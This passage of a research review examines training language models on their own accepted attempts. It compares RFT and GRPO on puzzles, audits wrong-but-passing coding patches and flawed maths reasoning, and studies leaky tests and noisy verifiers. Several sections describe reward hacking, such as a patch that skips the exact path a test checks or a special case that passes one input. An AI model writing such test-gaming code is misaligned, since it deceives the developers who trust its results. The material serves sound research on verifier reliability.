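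The model was Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model without chat training. Chaudhry let it attempt each puzzle eight times and called a puzzle easy if at least six attempts were right, hard if at most one was, and medium otherwise. The three training sets were 100 easy puzzles, 100 puzzles of mixed difficulty, and the 73 puzzles from the mixed set that the model solved sometimes but not always.

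For RFT, the untrained model made 192 attempts at each puzzle, and training used all the correct ones. GRPO updated the model's weights 300 times, each time after a batch of 64 attempts, eight at each of eight puzzles. Each method therefore had 19,200 attempts on the easy and mixed sets, but RFT had only 14,016 on the set of 73. Chaudhry tried nine settings for RFT on each set and kept the best, but used a single published recipe for GRPO, so any lead GRPO had is unlikely to be due to poor tuning of RFT. Chaudhry ran each method three times on each training set.

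The test used 300 new puzzles from the same generator, a third at each difficulty level. *Greedy accuracy* is the score when the model always writes the most likely next word. *Sampled accuracy* is the average score when it picks randomly among likely words. The last column covers the first 100 test puzzles. All figures are percentages, and the ranges span the three training sets.

| Training | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy | At least one correct in 64 attempts |
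|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 42.5 | 98.0 |
| RFT, one round | 65.9 to 69.6 | 51.2 to 54.4 | 94.0 to 96.3 |
| RFT, three rounds | 70.1 | 58.5 | 96.7 |
| GRPO | 74.3 to 78.8 | 70.1 to 77.1 | 95.7 to 96.7 |
| Reward for format only | 63.7 | 60.3 | 94.0 |
| Random reward | 47.7 | 33.6 | 91.0 |

One round of RFT changed greedy accuracy little. GRPO beat RFT by 8.4 points on the easy set, 9.2 on the mixed set and 10.9 on the set of 73. Chaudhry registered the comparison on the set of 73, with a criterion for success, before training began. The other two comparisons came after the test results were known, but they are fairer because both methods made the same number of attempts.

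Chaudhry had also predicted that training on the 73 selected puzzles would let RFT recover most of GRPO's lead. GRPO learns nothing from a puzzle when all eight attempts get the same mark, so part of its advantage might have come from ignoring puzzles that were too easy or too hard. The prediction failed, as RFT scored 66.9% when trained on the selected puzzles and 69.6% when trained on the full mixed set.

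Drawing new attempts from the improving model helped a little. Three rounds of RFT on the selected puzzles recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points. That gain is not much larger than the 2.3-point change that could come from running the same model on a different machine. The rest of the gap could come from learning from failures, from 300 refreshes instead of three, or from other differences the experiment didn't separate.

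RFT might have done better with a different setup. Chaudhry kept every correct attempt, so easy puzzles dominated the data, and only 595 of the 7,961 attempts in the mixed set came from hard ones. Limiting the number of attempts kept per puzzle would have changed that. Chaudhry also cites Xiong and colleagues (2025), who found that a method that learns only from successes came close to GRPO. Their version generated new attempts at every step and had about 860,000 problems to choose from, while Chaudhry's had at most 100.

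Scale may also help explain why self-training worked for Xue's desktop agent and not for Lauffer's coding agents. Xue's team started with 20,000 samples, while Lauffer's larger student model had roughly 2,500 successful attempts to learn from. This is only a guess, because the two projects differ in many other ways.

### Formatting

Chaudhry trained two more models as controls, both with GRPO. One received random rewards and got worse. The other received a reward whenever it finished within the length limit and stated a final answer, right or wrong. Its sampled accuracy rose from 42.5% to 60.3%, more than RFT achieved after either one or three rounds.

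The model had learned to finish its answers properly, and the share of attempts with an explicit final answer rose from 77% to 99%. RFT raised it to between 82% and 85%. RFT's gain in sampled accuracy could therefore come entirely from formatting. Formatting can't explain all of GRPO's gain, because its sampled accuracy was 9.8 to 16.8 points above the format control's and its greedy accuracy also rose, while the format control's fell. Each control was run only once, so the exact figures are uncertain.

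Gains on a different benchmark also don't show that practice with number puzzles improved school mathematics. On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, the untrained model scored 88.0%, the one-round RFT models between 90.9% and 91.9%, and the GRPO models between 92.7% and 93.3%. The control model, trained with the format reward, scored 93.2%, which is above all the one-round RFT models and within the range of the GRPO models.

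An agent has more formatting to learn than a model that answers puzzles. It has to call tools correctly, keep to the scaffold's conventions and submit before it runs out of steps. The studies by Lauffer's and Xue's teams have no control like Chaudhry's, but Slinko and colleagues made a comparison that comes close. Their student gained almost as much from failed attempts as from passing ones. The failed attempts contained thousands of correct tool calls and a good deal of sensible searching and editing, but no fix that passed. At least part of a student's gain from a teacher's successes is probably this sort of fluency.

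Fluency is useful, since an agent that never submits its patch is no help. But it isn't evidence that the agent understands bugs better, and it would raise scores just as much for an agent that exploits the tests.

### New ability or greater reliability

The untrained model solved 98.0% of the first 100 test puzzles at least once in 64 attempts each. The GRPO models solved between 95.7% and 96.7%, but the difference is within the uncertainty for 100 puzzles. Chaudhry concludes that GRPO made the model reliably solve puzzles it could already solve occasionally. This agrees with Yue and colleagues (2025), who argued that reinforcement learning with automatic checks concentrates a model on solutions it could already produce and doesn't extend what it can solve. Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that learning only from correct attempts makes a model more likely to solve a problem on a single attempt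 but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts.

The result from Yue and colleagues may mean that training on successes mostly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, but there are several reasons not to draw that conclusion from it.

The puzzles were a poor test of new ability because the untrained model could already solve almost all of them. If it solves 98 of 100, a trained model can solve at most two more. The comparison can reveal a loss of ability, but a fair test of new ability needs problems that the untrained model fails to solve in hundreds of attempts.

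Allowing many attempts also makes it more likely that wrong reasoning will reach the right answer by chance. Some of the puzzles ask for a small count or a minimum. If faulty working produces the right integer 5% of the time, 64 attempts will include at least one correct answer 96% of the time. An untrained model could then appear to have an ability it lacks. Counting an attempt only when its working is also correct would lower both models' scores, probably the untrained model's more.

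The training was also short, at 300 updates on at most 100 puzzles. Going further is hard because a model can't learn directly from successes it never has. The untrained model solved only 95 of the 100 mixed puzzles in 192 attempts at each, so RFT had no successful attempts to imitate on the other five. Any progress on such puzzles has to carry over from others.

Some skill carried over to held-out puzzles. On hard test puzzles, greedy accuracy was 29.0% before training, between 23.3% and 29.7% after one round of RFT, and between 40.7% and 58.0% after GRPO. The models that scored 40.7% had trained only on easy puzzles. On a separate set with longer ranges and more steps, the length limit cut off too many of the GRPO models' answers for a fair comparison. When Chaudhry doubled the limit, models trained with GRPO on the selected puzzles scored 11.5 points higher than the corresponding RFT models.

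Xue and colleagues found that their 32-billion-parameter desktop agent outperformed its base model at every value of k they tried, including by 4.93 points at k = 16. But the trained agent also had the new set of actions, which made some tasks possible for the first time, so the result doesn't show whether training on successes taught it anything the base model couldn't do.

### Whether reliability counts as competence

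Under the definition of genuine competence, an improvement can count even if the untrained model could already succeed sometimes. A student who used to get a third of long division problems right and now gets nearly all of them right has become better at long division, even if every step was already familiar.

Reliability matters more when the user can't check the result. Someone with a perfect verifier could run the untrained model 64 times and keep the correct answer, so training would mainly save computing time. Most people who use an agent have no such verifier and must rely on a single answer. For them, the rise in sampled accuracy from 42.5% to 77.1% in Chaudhry's best GRPO condition is a large improvement. Retrying also doesn't help when an agent has already sent the wrong email or deleted a file.

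On long tasks, reliability and ability become harder to tell apart. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a mistake on any step makes the whole task fail. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about one attempt in 38,000, so it would look incapable in 64 attempts. At 98% per step, it will finish 13% of attempts and almost certainly succeed at least once in 64. The agent can now do a task that was out of reach without having learned any new kind of step. Real agents can often recover from mistakes, so the effect is usually less extreme.

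Reliability should therefore count as competence when it holds on held-out tasks and controls rule out formatting as the cause. Chaudhry's GRPO models meet that standard on new puzzles of the same kind, where the exact check leaves little room for false positives. The single-round RFT models don't, because their greedy accuracy barely changed and a reward for formatting alone raised sampled accuracy more than RFT did. So training on successes may build little skill even when no exploit is available, and a low rate of hacking isn't enough to show that such training mainly improves skill.

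Exploits can become more reliable in the same way, so greater reliability isn't always good. Chaudhry's puzzles couldn't show this because their verifier accepts only the right integer.

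## How much of the accepted training data is wrong

Software tests are less exact than the answer to a number puzzle, so they accept some wrong patches. In three public collections of coding attempts, reviewers judged between 2% and 7% of the accepted patches wrong. For a small model's own attempts, the share was about a quarter. In mathematics, a filter that checks only the final answer keeps solutions with correct answers, but the reasoning in many of them is invalid.

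### Running both patches on the same inputs

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, checked the 5,016 accepted attempts behind SWE-agent-LM-32B, the open coding agent trained on Claude's successes. The tasks come from SWE-smith, whose developers planted bugs in working code, so the reference solution undoes the bug. Rajan recovered 3,973 submitted patches, and 280 matched the reference solution. From the rest, Rajan took one patch per task in 12 repositories.

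Two patches can look different and do the same thing, so Rajan next ran them. For each task, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and marks which ones the issue (the user's report) describes. Rajan ran the script twice on the reference solution, to discard inputs with unstable results, and once on the accepted patch. This gave a usable comparison for 873 patches.

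For the page-count bug, such a script might try 20, 21 and 31 results. The reference solution returns 2, 3 and 4 pages. The patch that adds 1 differs only at 20 results, where it returns 3 pages. The patch with a special case for 21 differs only at 31 results, where it also returns 3.

Of the 873 patches, 530 (60.7%) differed from the reference on at least one input, and 169 (19.4%) differed on a case that the issue describes. Opus 5.5 reviewed those 169 under a fixed rubric, using the issue, both patches and the results. It judged 60 wrong (6.9% of all 873), 91 harmless and 18 unclear.

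Rajan repeated the comparison on two more collections: R2E-Gym, which draws its tasks from real changes to software projects, and Open-SWE-Traces, a large set of attempts published by Nvidia.

| Collection | Patches compared | Differ on a case the issue describes | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 873 | 19.4% | 6.9% |
| R2E-Gym | 485 | 16.7% | 5.4% |
| Open-SWE-Traces | 384 | – | 2.3% |

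The SWE-smith and R2E-Gym figures exclude patches that match the reference. Including them would lower each rate of wrong patches by less than a percentage point.

The choice of repositories is a bigger concern, because Rajan didn't pick the 12 in SWE-smith or the five in R2E-Gym at random. But a second pass over the remaining SWE-smith attempts, with a cheaper model writing the scripts, brought the total to 324 wrong patches, or 6.5% of all 5,016 attempts. The 12 repositories therefore don't seem to have been unusual. For Open-SWE-Traces, Rajan sampled attempts from 229 repositories in proportion to how many accepted attempts each supplied. Only nine patches in that sample were wrong, so the 95% interval for the collection's error rate is wide, from 1.2% to 4.4%.

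### Harmless differences and missed errors

In both SWE-smith and R2E-Gym, the reviewer looked at cases described in the issue where the accepted patch and the reference solution differed, and judged only about a third of the differences to be errors. Many of the others concerned output order, formatting or random draws. In 15 of the harmless SWE-smith cases, the accepted patch followed the issue more closely than the reference did. R2E-Gym's reference solutions are real commits, which often include extras not requested in the issue, and a patch is not wrong for omitting them.

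An earlier method of comparing patches had the same problem. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that that method's developers could confirm only 28.6% of the differing patches they reviewed as incorrect, and couldn't judge most of them either way. The 19.4% is therefore much too high an estimate of how many SWE-smith patches are wrong.

The 6.9% may be too low, though. A script with a dozen inputs can miss the one that would expose an error, and the review could only clear differences that the script had found. The review also did not cover the 361 SWE-smith patches that differed from the reference only on inputs the issue doesn't describe. Some of those patches may have broken something that used to work.

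The 2.3% for Open-SWE-Traces is also a lower bound. Eight more patches were flagged as wrong by only one of two screening models, and Rajan left them out of the final review. If all eight were wrong, the rate would be 4.4%.

The verdicts also depend on the reviewer. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed the 169 SWE-smith differences without seeing the first verdicts, it agreed on 56 of the 60 patches the first reviewer had judged wrong and judged 32 others wrong. The rate of wrong patches is therefore 6.4% if both reviewers must agree and 10.5% if one is enough.

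No person labelled any of these cases. Claude models produced the SWE-smith attempts, wrote the scripts and did the reviews, so they may share blind spots. The evidence that the patches behave differently from the reference is firmer, because for 55 of the 60, Rajan's pipeline produced a test that the reference passes and the accepted patch fails. A model still judged whether that difference makes the patch wrong.

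### A small model's own attempts

SWE-smith's attempts are distillation data. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a model's own attempts. They had Qwen3.5-9B try 512 SWE-Gym tasks eight times each and collected 1,854 distinct patches that passed the tests.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each labelled every patch. The team counted a patch as wrong only if both models labelled it incorrect and a script showed that it broke something that had worked before. By this rule, 26.1% of the patches were wrong. Both models labelled 36.6% correct, and the remaining 37.3% were undetermined. Of the 432 tasks with at least one passing patch, 224 had at least one that was wrong.

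Two of the researchers also checked 15 of the patches counted as wrong. One agreed with 10 of the verdicts and the other with 12. If those agreement rates held across the whole set, between 17% and 21% of the passing patches would be wrong, but 15 patches are too few to correct the estimate reliably.

The audits by Rajan and by Zhang and colleagues catch different mistakes, as the page-count bug shows. With 20 results, the original code and the reference both return 2 pages, but the patch that adds 1 returns 3. The patch broke a case that had worked, so Zhang's rule can count it. Rajan's review might miss it because the user complained about a missing last result, not an empty page.

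The original code was already wrong for 31 results, and the special case for 21 doesn't fix that. The patch breaks nothing new, so Zhang's rule doesn't count it, but Rajan's review probably would because the case is close to the user's complaint. Each rate leaves out many of the errors that the other includes, so the true error rate in either collection could be higher.

The model's size may explain some of the gap between 6.9% and 26.1%, since a weaker model's accepted attempts are more often wrong under the same tests. About half of Qwen's attempts on these tasks passed. If 26.1% of those passes were wrong, the tests accepted roughly a fifth of its wrong attempts, four times the 5% assumed in the earlier examples.

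That estimate is rough because Zhang and colleagues counted each distinct patch once. If correct patches are duplicated more often than wrong ones, the wrong share of all accepted attempts is lower than 26.1%.

The 512 tasks were also cleaner than usual because the team had audited them and repaired or removed tasks whose tests reject correct solutions. The team found this fault in 55% of the SWE-Gym tasks whose tests they judged. The share of accepted training data that is wrong would probably be higher in the original collection.

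Even strong models can produce many passing attempts that are wrong. Yao and colleagues examined 4,487 passing attempts by frontier models on five coding benchmarks. For each attempt, one agent wrote new tests for requirements in the task description that the patch might violate, and kept only the tests that the reference solution passed. A second agent then rejected tests that demanded more than the description did. By this method, 34.4% of the passing attempts violated at least one requirement. A single violation was enough to count, and some of the tasks are long engineering projects with many requirements.

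The measured error rate can depend heavily on the method. On a benchmark called DeepSWE, Yao and colleagues refuted 43.5% of passing attempts, while Rajan's leaderboard check confirmed only 0.9% as wrong. The two studies checked different attempts, and they also used different standards of proof. Rajan counted a patch as wrong only if running it showed a difference on a stated requirement and three model verdicts went against it. This standard is strict, so the low rate doesn't mean that the other accepted patches are right.

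Weak tests are also more common than wrong data. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) reports that the tests for 5,351 of 17,861 training tasks, about 30%, accepted a plausible but wrong patch written from the issue alone. The share of wrong patches in the data also depends on how often a model submits such a patch when it is trying to solve the task.

### Careless work and patches aimed at the test

Some of the wrong patches Rajan describes are partial or careless work. In one, a library that should register 589 components registers only 400, and the tests don't detect the missing ones. Others are tailored to the test, such as one that detects the exact path the test checks and skips it. The special case for 21 results would belong in this second group.

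Rajan doesn't report how many of the 60 SWE-smith patches belong in each group. Only the nine wrong patches from Open-SWE-Traces have a breakdown. Seven were incomplete or broke something else. The other two passed because the tests checked only work unrelated to the issue, from the same upstream change. None of the nine descriptions mentions code aimed at a test. With only nine cases, though, patches with such code could still make up a quarter of the wrong ones in that collection.

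Honest mistakes probably outnumber reward hacks by even more in SWE-Gym, because the agent never sees the tests that grade it. It could guess what they check from the example in the issue, but it can't copy their inputs. So most of the 26.1% are probably honest mistakes, although Zhang and colleagues counted broken behaviour, not intent. Yao and colleagues come closest to measuring the split directly on benchmarks, since their auditing agent distinguishes reward hacks from attempts that pass but are incorrect. Nobody seems to have published such a split for a large sample of training data.

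Even without the split, Rajan's figures show that detected exploits make up at most 10.5% of the SWE-smith patches compared, which is the share that either reviewer judged wrong. The descriptions suggest a much lower figure. But a patch that handles only the exact example in the issue would agree with the reference on that example. It would be among the 361 patches that the review didn't cover, unless the script tried a similar case and marked it as one the issue describes.

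The claim's first premise is that accepted attempts are mostly honest and mostly solve the task as its author meant. Most accepted patches in all four collections look like honest attempts. The evidence also suggests that most are correct in SWE-smith, R2E-Gym and Open-SWE-Traces, with the caveat about unreviewed differences. Correctness is less certain for the 9-billion-parameter model's own attempts, which are closer to what the claim is about. Between 37% and 74% of its distinct passing patches are correct, depending on how many of the undetermined ones are correct, so most could be wrong.

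Correct patches can also come from careless work. The share of successful attempts that Sahoo and colleagues classed as lucky ranged from 0.5% for one model to 23.2% for another, so a developer can't assume one average applies to every source of data.

### Correct answers with invalid reasoning

In mathematics, the usual outcome filter compares the final answer with an answer key. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) describes the result as a "clean training signal". The accepted answers are correct if the key is right, but the model also learns from the reasoning behind them. Mathematics papers often call a correct answer with faulty reasoning a false positive. Under the definitions used for coding agents, it is a lucky success, because the final result is correct.

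In *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), mathematics graduate students read solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained with rewards for correct answers. The models answered 117 of 146 competition problems correctly, but only 49.6% of those correct answers had sound reasoning. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, none of the 13 correct answers had sound reasoning.

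Some of the problems came from OpenMathReasoning, a collection that developers use for fine-tuning. The counts in the paper's table suggest that 42.3% of the correct answers to these problems had unsound reasoning and 57.7% had sound reasoning. The paper's text instead says that 57.7% of sampled solutions are flawed.

These readers applied a strict standard, failing a solution if any step had a logical gap, an incorrect operation or an unjustified conclusion. Inferring a rule from a few examples also counted as an error, even when the rule was true. A contestant who only has to write down a number might reasonably work this way, but the solution wouldn't count as a proof.

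Newer models did much better in a study with a looser standard. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected solutions to 79 difficult physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Physicists and models looked for the first false step in each solution, and the lead author settled disagreements. Of 154 solutions with correct answers, 24 (16%) contained a false step. An omitted proof didn't count as an error. The subject, the models and the standard all differ from those in Guo's study, so better models may not be the only reason for the improvement.

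Answer keys can be wrong. In the same study, Yeadon and colleagues closely examined 99 questions and found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. An answer filter would discard correct solutions to those questions and keep any that matched the wrong answer.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people check solutions by older open models, ignoring slips that didn't affect the answer. The share of correct answers with flawed reasoning was higher on harder benchmarks. Specialised training mattered more than size in one comparison, where a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model had a lower share than a 70-billion-parameter general model.

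In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had the model Qwen3-32B judge correct answers from three models and found flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of them. The share was highest on problems a model rarely solved, as the earlier formula for wrong attempts predicts. But when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, the share stayed near 30% even as accuracy rose.

The answer reward doesn't distinguish sound reasoning from flawed reasoning, which may be why the share didn't fall. The judge may also have contributed. Ding and colleagues found that many models are overcritical and flag things like an unsimplified fraction. If their judge wrongly flagged a steady portion of sound solutions, the measured share would stay above zero no matter how well the model reasoned.

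In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted such flawed solutions from a 4-billion-parameter model trained on answer rewards into six patterns, with help from four annotators. The most common pattern, with 34 cases, was using an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by a quantity that might be zero. In 15 cases, the error had no effect on the answer.

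In another 21 cases, the reasoning broke down and then the correct expression appeared without a derivation. The team calls these "Miracle Steps" and suspects that the model had memorised some of the answers. To test this, they had the model answer without any reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other flaws. An answer filter can't detect memorisation, because memorised and derived answers both match the key.

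Mang and colleagues also gave stronger models 32 questions on which every correct answer from their small model had relied on bad reasoning. GPT-5's reasoning was flawed in 4 of its 29 correct answers, and o4-mini's in 12 of 25. Because the questions were selected for flawed reasoning, these rates don't apply to ordinary training data.

Flawed reasoning also inflates scores measured over many attempts. Given 1,024 attempts at each problem in a 2024 competition, the small model produced at least one solution with sound reasoning for 26.7% of the problems. Its score was 31.2 percentage points higher when only the answer counted. This supports the earlier caution that pass@k can overstate an untrained model's abilities.

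A filter that checks only the final answer keeps sound derivations, but also guesses from a pattern, memorised answers and derivations with errors that happen not to matter. Most of the flawed attempts look like gaps in rigour rather than attempts to deceive the grader. Sound derivations made up about half of what the filter kept on olympiad problems attempted by models from early 2025, and they probably make up most of it on easier problems or with recent frontier models.

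## What a model learns from tests that accept wrong answers

To see what a model learns from wrong solutions, researchers can train two copies of it on the same tasks, one with weak tests and one with stronger ones. Counting the wrong solutions in the training data doesn't show this. In a study of leaky test suites, Zhang made this comparison with small models and short Python problems. The weak tests rewarded many wrong programs, but the models trained with them ended up almost as capable as those trained with the stronger tests. Some other experiments found much larger losses in capability. The size of the loss seems to depend partly on whether one wrong approach can pass the tests for many tasks.

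### The same tasks under two test suites

The problems come from MBPP, one of the two collections of short Python problems that Stroebl and colleagues used. Each problem has about three original tests, and a later project, MBPP+, generated about 105 more. Zhang trained two copies of a model with GRPO, one with the original tests as the verifier and the other with only the extra tests. Everything else was the same, including the 250 training tasks, the random seeds and the 400 training steps.

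Zhang ran both versions with five seeds, then repeated the experiment with two more model families. The three models were Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5 billion parameters), DeepSeek-Coder (1.3 billion) and Llama 3.2 (1 billion).

Before training, Zhang also measured each task's *leakiness*: among solutions that pass the original tests, the share that fail the extra ones. The untrained model wrote 16 solutions per task, and Zhang ran both test suites on each one. If ten of the 16 pass the original tests and four of those ten fail the extra ones, the leakiness is 0.4.

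After training, all the models attempted 128 other MBPP problems and 164 problems from HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests. Every model's solutions were graded with the extra tests, regardless of which test suite had determined its reward during training.

Zhang preregistered the main comparisons, choosing the measurements and the criteria for judging them before seeing the results. Zhang labels these findings confirmatory and analyses chosen afterwards exploratory. Exploratory findings deserve less trust because a researcher who tries many analyses will find some striking patterns by chance.

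### More reward, but little difference in skill

In the main confirmatory comparison, the Qwen models trained on the extra tests solved only 0.20 percentage points more of the held-out problems. The upper 95% confidence bound on that gap was 0.75 points, below the 1.5-point loss that Zhang had set out in advance to rule out.

However, training didn't improve either group much. The Qwen models gained 2.3 to 2.9 points on held-out MBPP problems and 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval+. A loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of the average gain. The experiment therefore rules out a large loss in absolute terms, but weak tests could still have reduced the gain from training substantially. The Llama results are less certain, and on the held-out MBPP problems alone they can't rule out a loss of 1.5 points.

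The two groups differed much more on the training tasks. The Qwen models with the weak tests collected 8.37 points more reward than those with the extra tests because of false positives. The models with the weak tests made 2,821 attempts that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, which was 8.8% of all their attempts and about 15% of the rewarded ones. A developer watching the training reward would have seen progress that largely disappeared on new problems.

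Leakiness measured beforehand predicted which tasks would produce these false positives. Its rank correlation with the false-positive share of rewarded attempts was 0.80, and 0.79 after adjusting for task difficulty. On the 77 training tasks with measured leaks, 45.9% of rewarded attempts were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. These results are also confirmatory. They suggest a precaution that takes little work, since repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of the false positives.

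A correct program can fail an extra test. In one problem, the program must find the length of the longest run of capital letters in a text. The reference solution that supplies the expected answers for the extra tests has a bug, so a program that correctly returns 1 for "Aaa" fails because the expected answer is 0.

Zhang therefore classified all 2,821 false positives under written rules and confirmed that 47.57% were truly wrong, with an uncertainty range of 36.4% to 60.5%. This finding is exploratory. The figure began at 68.84% and fell as Zhang found more faults in the extra tests. The final figure implies that about 7% of the rewarded attempts were wrong, close to the rate Rajan found for SWE-smith patches.

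| Finding | Status | Qwen | DeepSeek-Coder | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between leakiness and false positives | Confirmatory | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Extra false positives on leaky training tasks | Confirmatory | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points |
| False positives confirmed as wrong code | Exploratory | 47.6% | 45.4% | 62.8% |
| Lead of the extra-test models on leaky held-out tasks | Exploratory | 1.6 points | −1.4 points | Positive but inconclusive |

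The last row is only weak evidence of harm that doesn't show up in the overall average. On the 47 held-out MBPP tasks with leaks, the Qwen models trained on weak tests gained 1.6 points less than the others, while on the remaining 81 tasks there was almost no difference. But five tasks account for 60% of that gap, and the DeepSeek-Coder models showed the opposite pattern. Zhang also tried 106 ways of dividing the tasks into leaky and clean. After adjusting for that choice, the probability of getting such a strong result by chance was between 9% and 39%, depending on the method.

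### Selection or learned exploitation

There are two explanations for the wrong programs a trained model writes. In *selection*, the model already wrote such programs before training, and the tests fail to filter them out. In *learned exploitation*, training teaches the model to pass the tests without solving the problem, which should become more common as training continues. Zhang argues for selection on three grounds.

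First, false positives didn't grow as a share of rewarded attempts. In the Qwen runs, they made up 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference within the noise. The share was also flat for Llama and fell slightly for DeepSeek-Coder. Zhang then ran new 800-step experiments on Llama and DeepSeek-Coder, with preregistered criteria, and again found no growth. The result is convincing for DeepSeek-Coder, but the Llama runs had about a 63% chance of missing a rise of four percentage points.

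Second, the untrained models already made the same mistakes. Zhang ran the untrained models on 11 problems with persistent false positives. On nine of them, the typical wrong output made up at least as large a share of the untrained models' false positives as of the trained models'. The analysis is exploratory, and other ways of combining the data give a count of seven or ten.

Third, the wrong programs don't seem to share a single trick. On the problem that produced the most persistent false positives, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. A search through all three families' false positives found no signs of code aimed at the tests.

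These findings fit the earlier arithmetic for a single task, in which filtering leaves the ratio of honest to wrong attempts unchanged. GRPO gives the same score to a false positive and a correct solution in the same group, so the reward doesn't favour either. In 12% to 14% of the groups where at least one attempt passed, every passing attempt was a false positive, so the model could only learn to write more wrong code from those groups.

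But selection can still be harmful. Although it explains where the wrong programs come from, it doesn't limit how common they can become, as the earlier hard-task example showed.

The training was also too short to show much about repeated reinforcement. Zhang's totals imply that each run made 6,400 attempts at 250 tasks in groups of eight, so the model visited each task only about three times, with eight attempts per visit. A wrong program had few chances to displace the alternatives, and doubling the number of steps would have raised the number of visits to only about six.

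The models and tasks may also have left little room for exploitation. A small model writing a short function has fewer ways to cheat than an agent that can search files and run commands. The search found no code aimed at the tests, so training probably had little deliberate exploitation to reinforce. The experiment is good evidence about training on honest mistakes, but much weaker evidence about training on deliberate exploits.

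Mistakes by stronger models may be harder to remove by review. In a separate exploratory test, Zhang asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, to judge code without running it. Given one correct and one wrong program from the small models, it would rate the correct one higher about 89% of the time, compared with only 62% for programs it had written itself. The two sets contain different programs, so the comparison doesn't show that the model is biased towards its own work.

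### Random and systematic errors

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found that training can tolerate a good deal of random error. They trained models of 4 to 9 billion parameters on MBPP with GRPO, using the share of tests passed as the reward. In their main experiments, they picked some groups of attempts at random and reversed every pass or fail result in them, making a new random choice each time a task came up.

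With clean marks, Qwen3-8B's best score on the validation problems averaged 90.0%. The average was 89.2% with the marks reversed for 15% of groups, 88.0% with 30% and 81.7% with 40%. The validation set had only 90 problems, and given the uncertainty, the loss at 15% could be as large as 2.6 points.

The arithmetic helps explain why the damage was small. If A is the score that GRPO would give an attempt under clean marks, and p is the share of groups reversed, the average score is

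(1 − 2p)A

At p = 0.15, the model gets the right push 85% of the time and the opposite push 15% of the time, so the average push is 70% of the original. The formula applies only to groups in which every attempt contains code to test.

At p = 0.5, the marks don't indicate which program is better, yet the score rose from 48.7% before training to 59.9%. Training still penalized answers without a code block, so some of that gain probably came from formatting, as in Chaudhry's control experiment. Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate gains in formatting from gains in coding.

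Reversing whole groups is also a fairly mild form of error. Qwen3-8B's best score was 88.6% when Plesner and colleagues reversed whole groups, and 86.4% when they reversed a random 10% of individual attempts in the same set of runs. When they reversed 10% of individual test results, it was 85.4%.

In two other runs, Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a language model that judged whether the code would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's best score was 87.1%. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4% and fell to 65.2%, even though the judge kept giving it higher marks. This would be consistent with the model learning what the judge wrongly accepts. But they did only one run with each judge, and they don't claim to have established the cause. They also say their results don't show robustness to persistent errors.

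Egashira and colleagues studied persistent errors in the arithmetic experiments described earlier. To find out why some planted faults only stopped progress while others destroyed the model's accuracy, they made the verifier accept any answer containing a chosen short phrase and repeated the training with many different phrases. They then compared the results with each phrase's *conditional advantage*,

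C(t) = the average of A*(y) over all attempts y that contain the phrase t

where A*(y) is the score GRPO would give the attempt under a perfect verifier. Suppose four of eight attempts at a problem are right. Each right attempt then scores 1 and each wrong one −1. If two right attempts and one wrong one contain the phrase, its conditional advantage is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. A positive value means that the phrase tends to accompany correct work.

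When a phrase was common at the start and had a negative conditional advantage, accuracy collapsed. When a common phrase had a positive conditional advantage, accuracy usually plateaued instead, because the model still did mostly sound work while receiving the undeserved reward. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage faded and did no harm.

The result for rare phrases supports the claim's third premise, that wrong attempts don't become a habit. An exploit can disappear even if nobody fixes the verifier, as long as the model rarely uses it and correct attempts are much more common. But the models could already solve about 20% of these problems before training. On a hard task, correct attempts may be as rare as the exploit, which makes the exploit less likely to disappear.

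A verifier that accepts fewer wrong answers doesn't always train a better model. In one experiment, Egashira and colleagues used a verifier that accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one, and the model's accuracy plateaued. They then accepted errors on only one side, either too high or too low. This halved the range of accepted errors but produced worse results, probably because it pushed the model's answers in that direction.

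Where accuracy had reached a plateau, using a perfect verifier for one training step in ten was enough to restore most of the progress. Where accuracy had collapsed, it took one step in two. In most cases the model kept using the phrase that triggered the fault, but learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

In their review, Gupta and Joshi separate errors that a model can learn to trigger from systematic errors that come with particular inputs. They associate the first kind with plateaus and collapse, and the second with a gradual loss of accuracy or a limited effect. The false positives in Zhang's experiment are closer to the second kind. When a test for the page-count bug is missing, the model is rewarded for a patch that adds 1, but adding 1 won't help it pass the tests for a date parser. By contrast, a word that the verifier accepts in any answer works on every problem. This difference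 may explain why Zhang found little harm while Egashira and colleagues found a great deal.

### Coding agents and rejection sampling

In a larger experiment with coding agents, *Arctic-SWE* found that stronger tests did improve what the model learned. It added tests to training tasks whose original tests had accepted a plausible but wrong patch, so that such shortcuts would be rejected. The new tests could check only behaviour that followed from the issue or was already established in the software, and the reference solution had to pass them. *Arctic-SWE* then compared training on 4,889 tasks with the original tests against training on the same tasks with the stronger tests.

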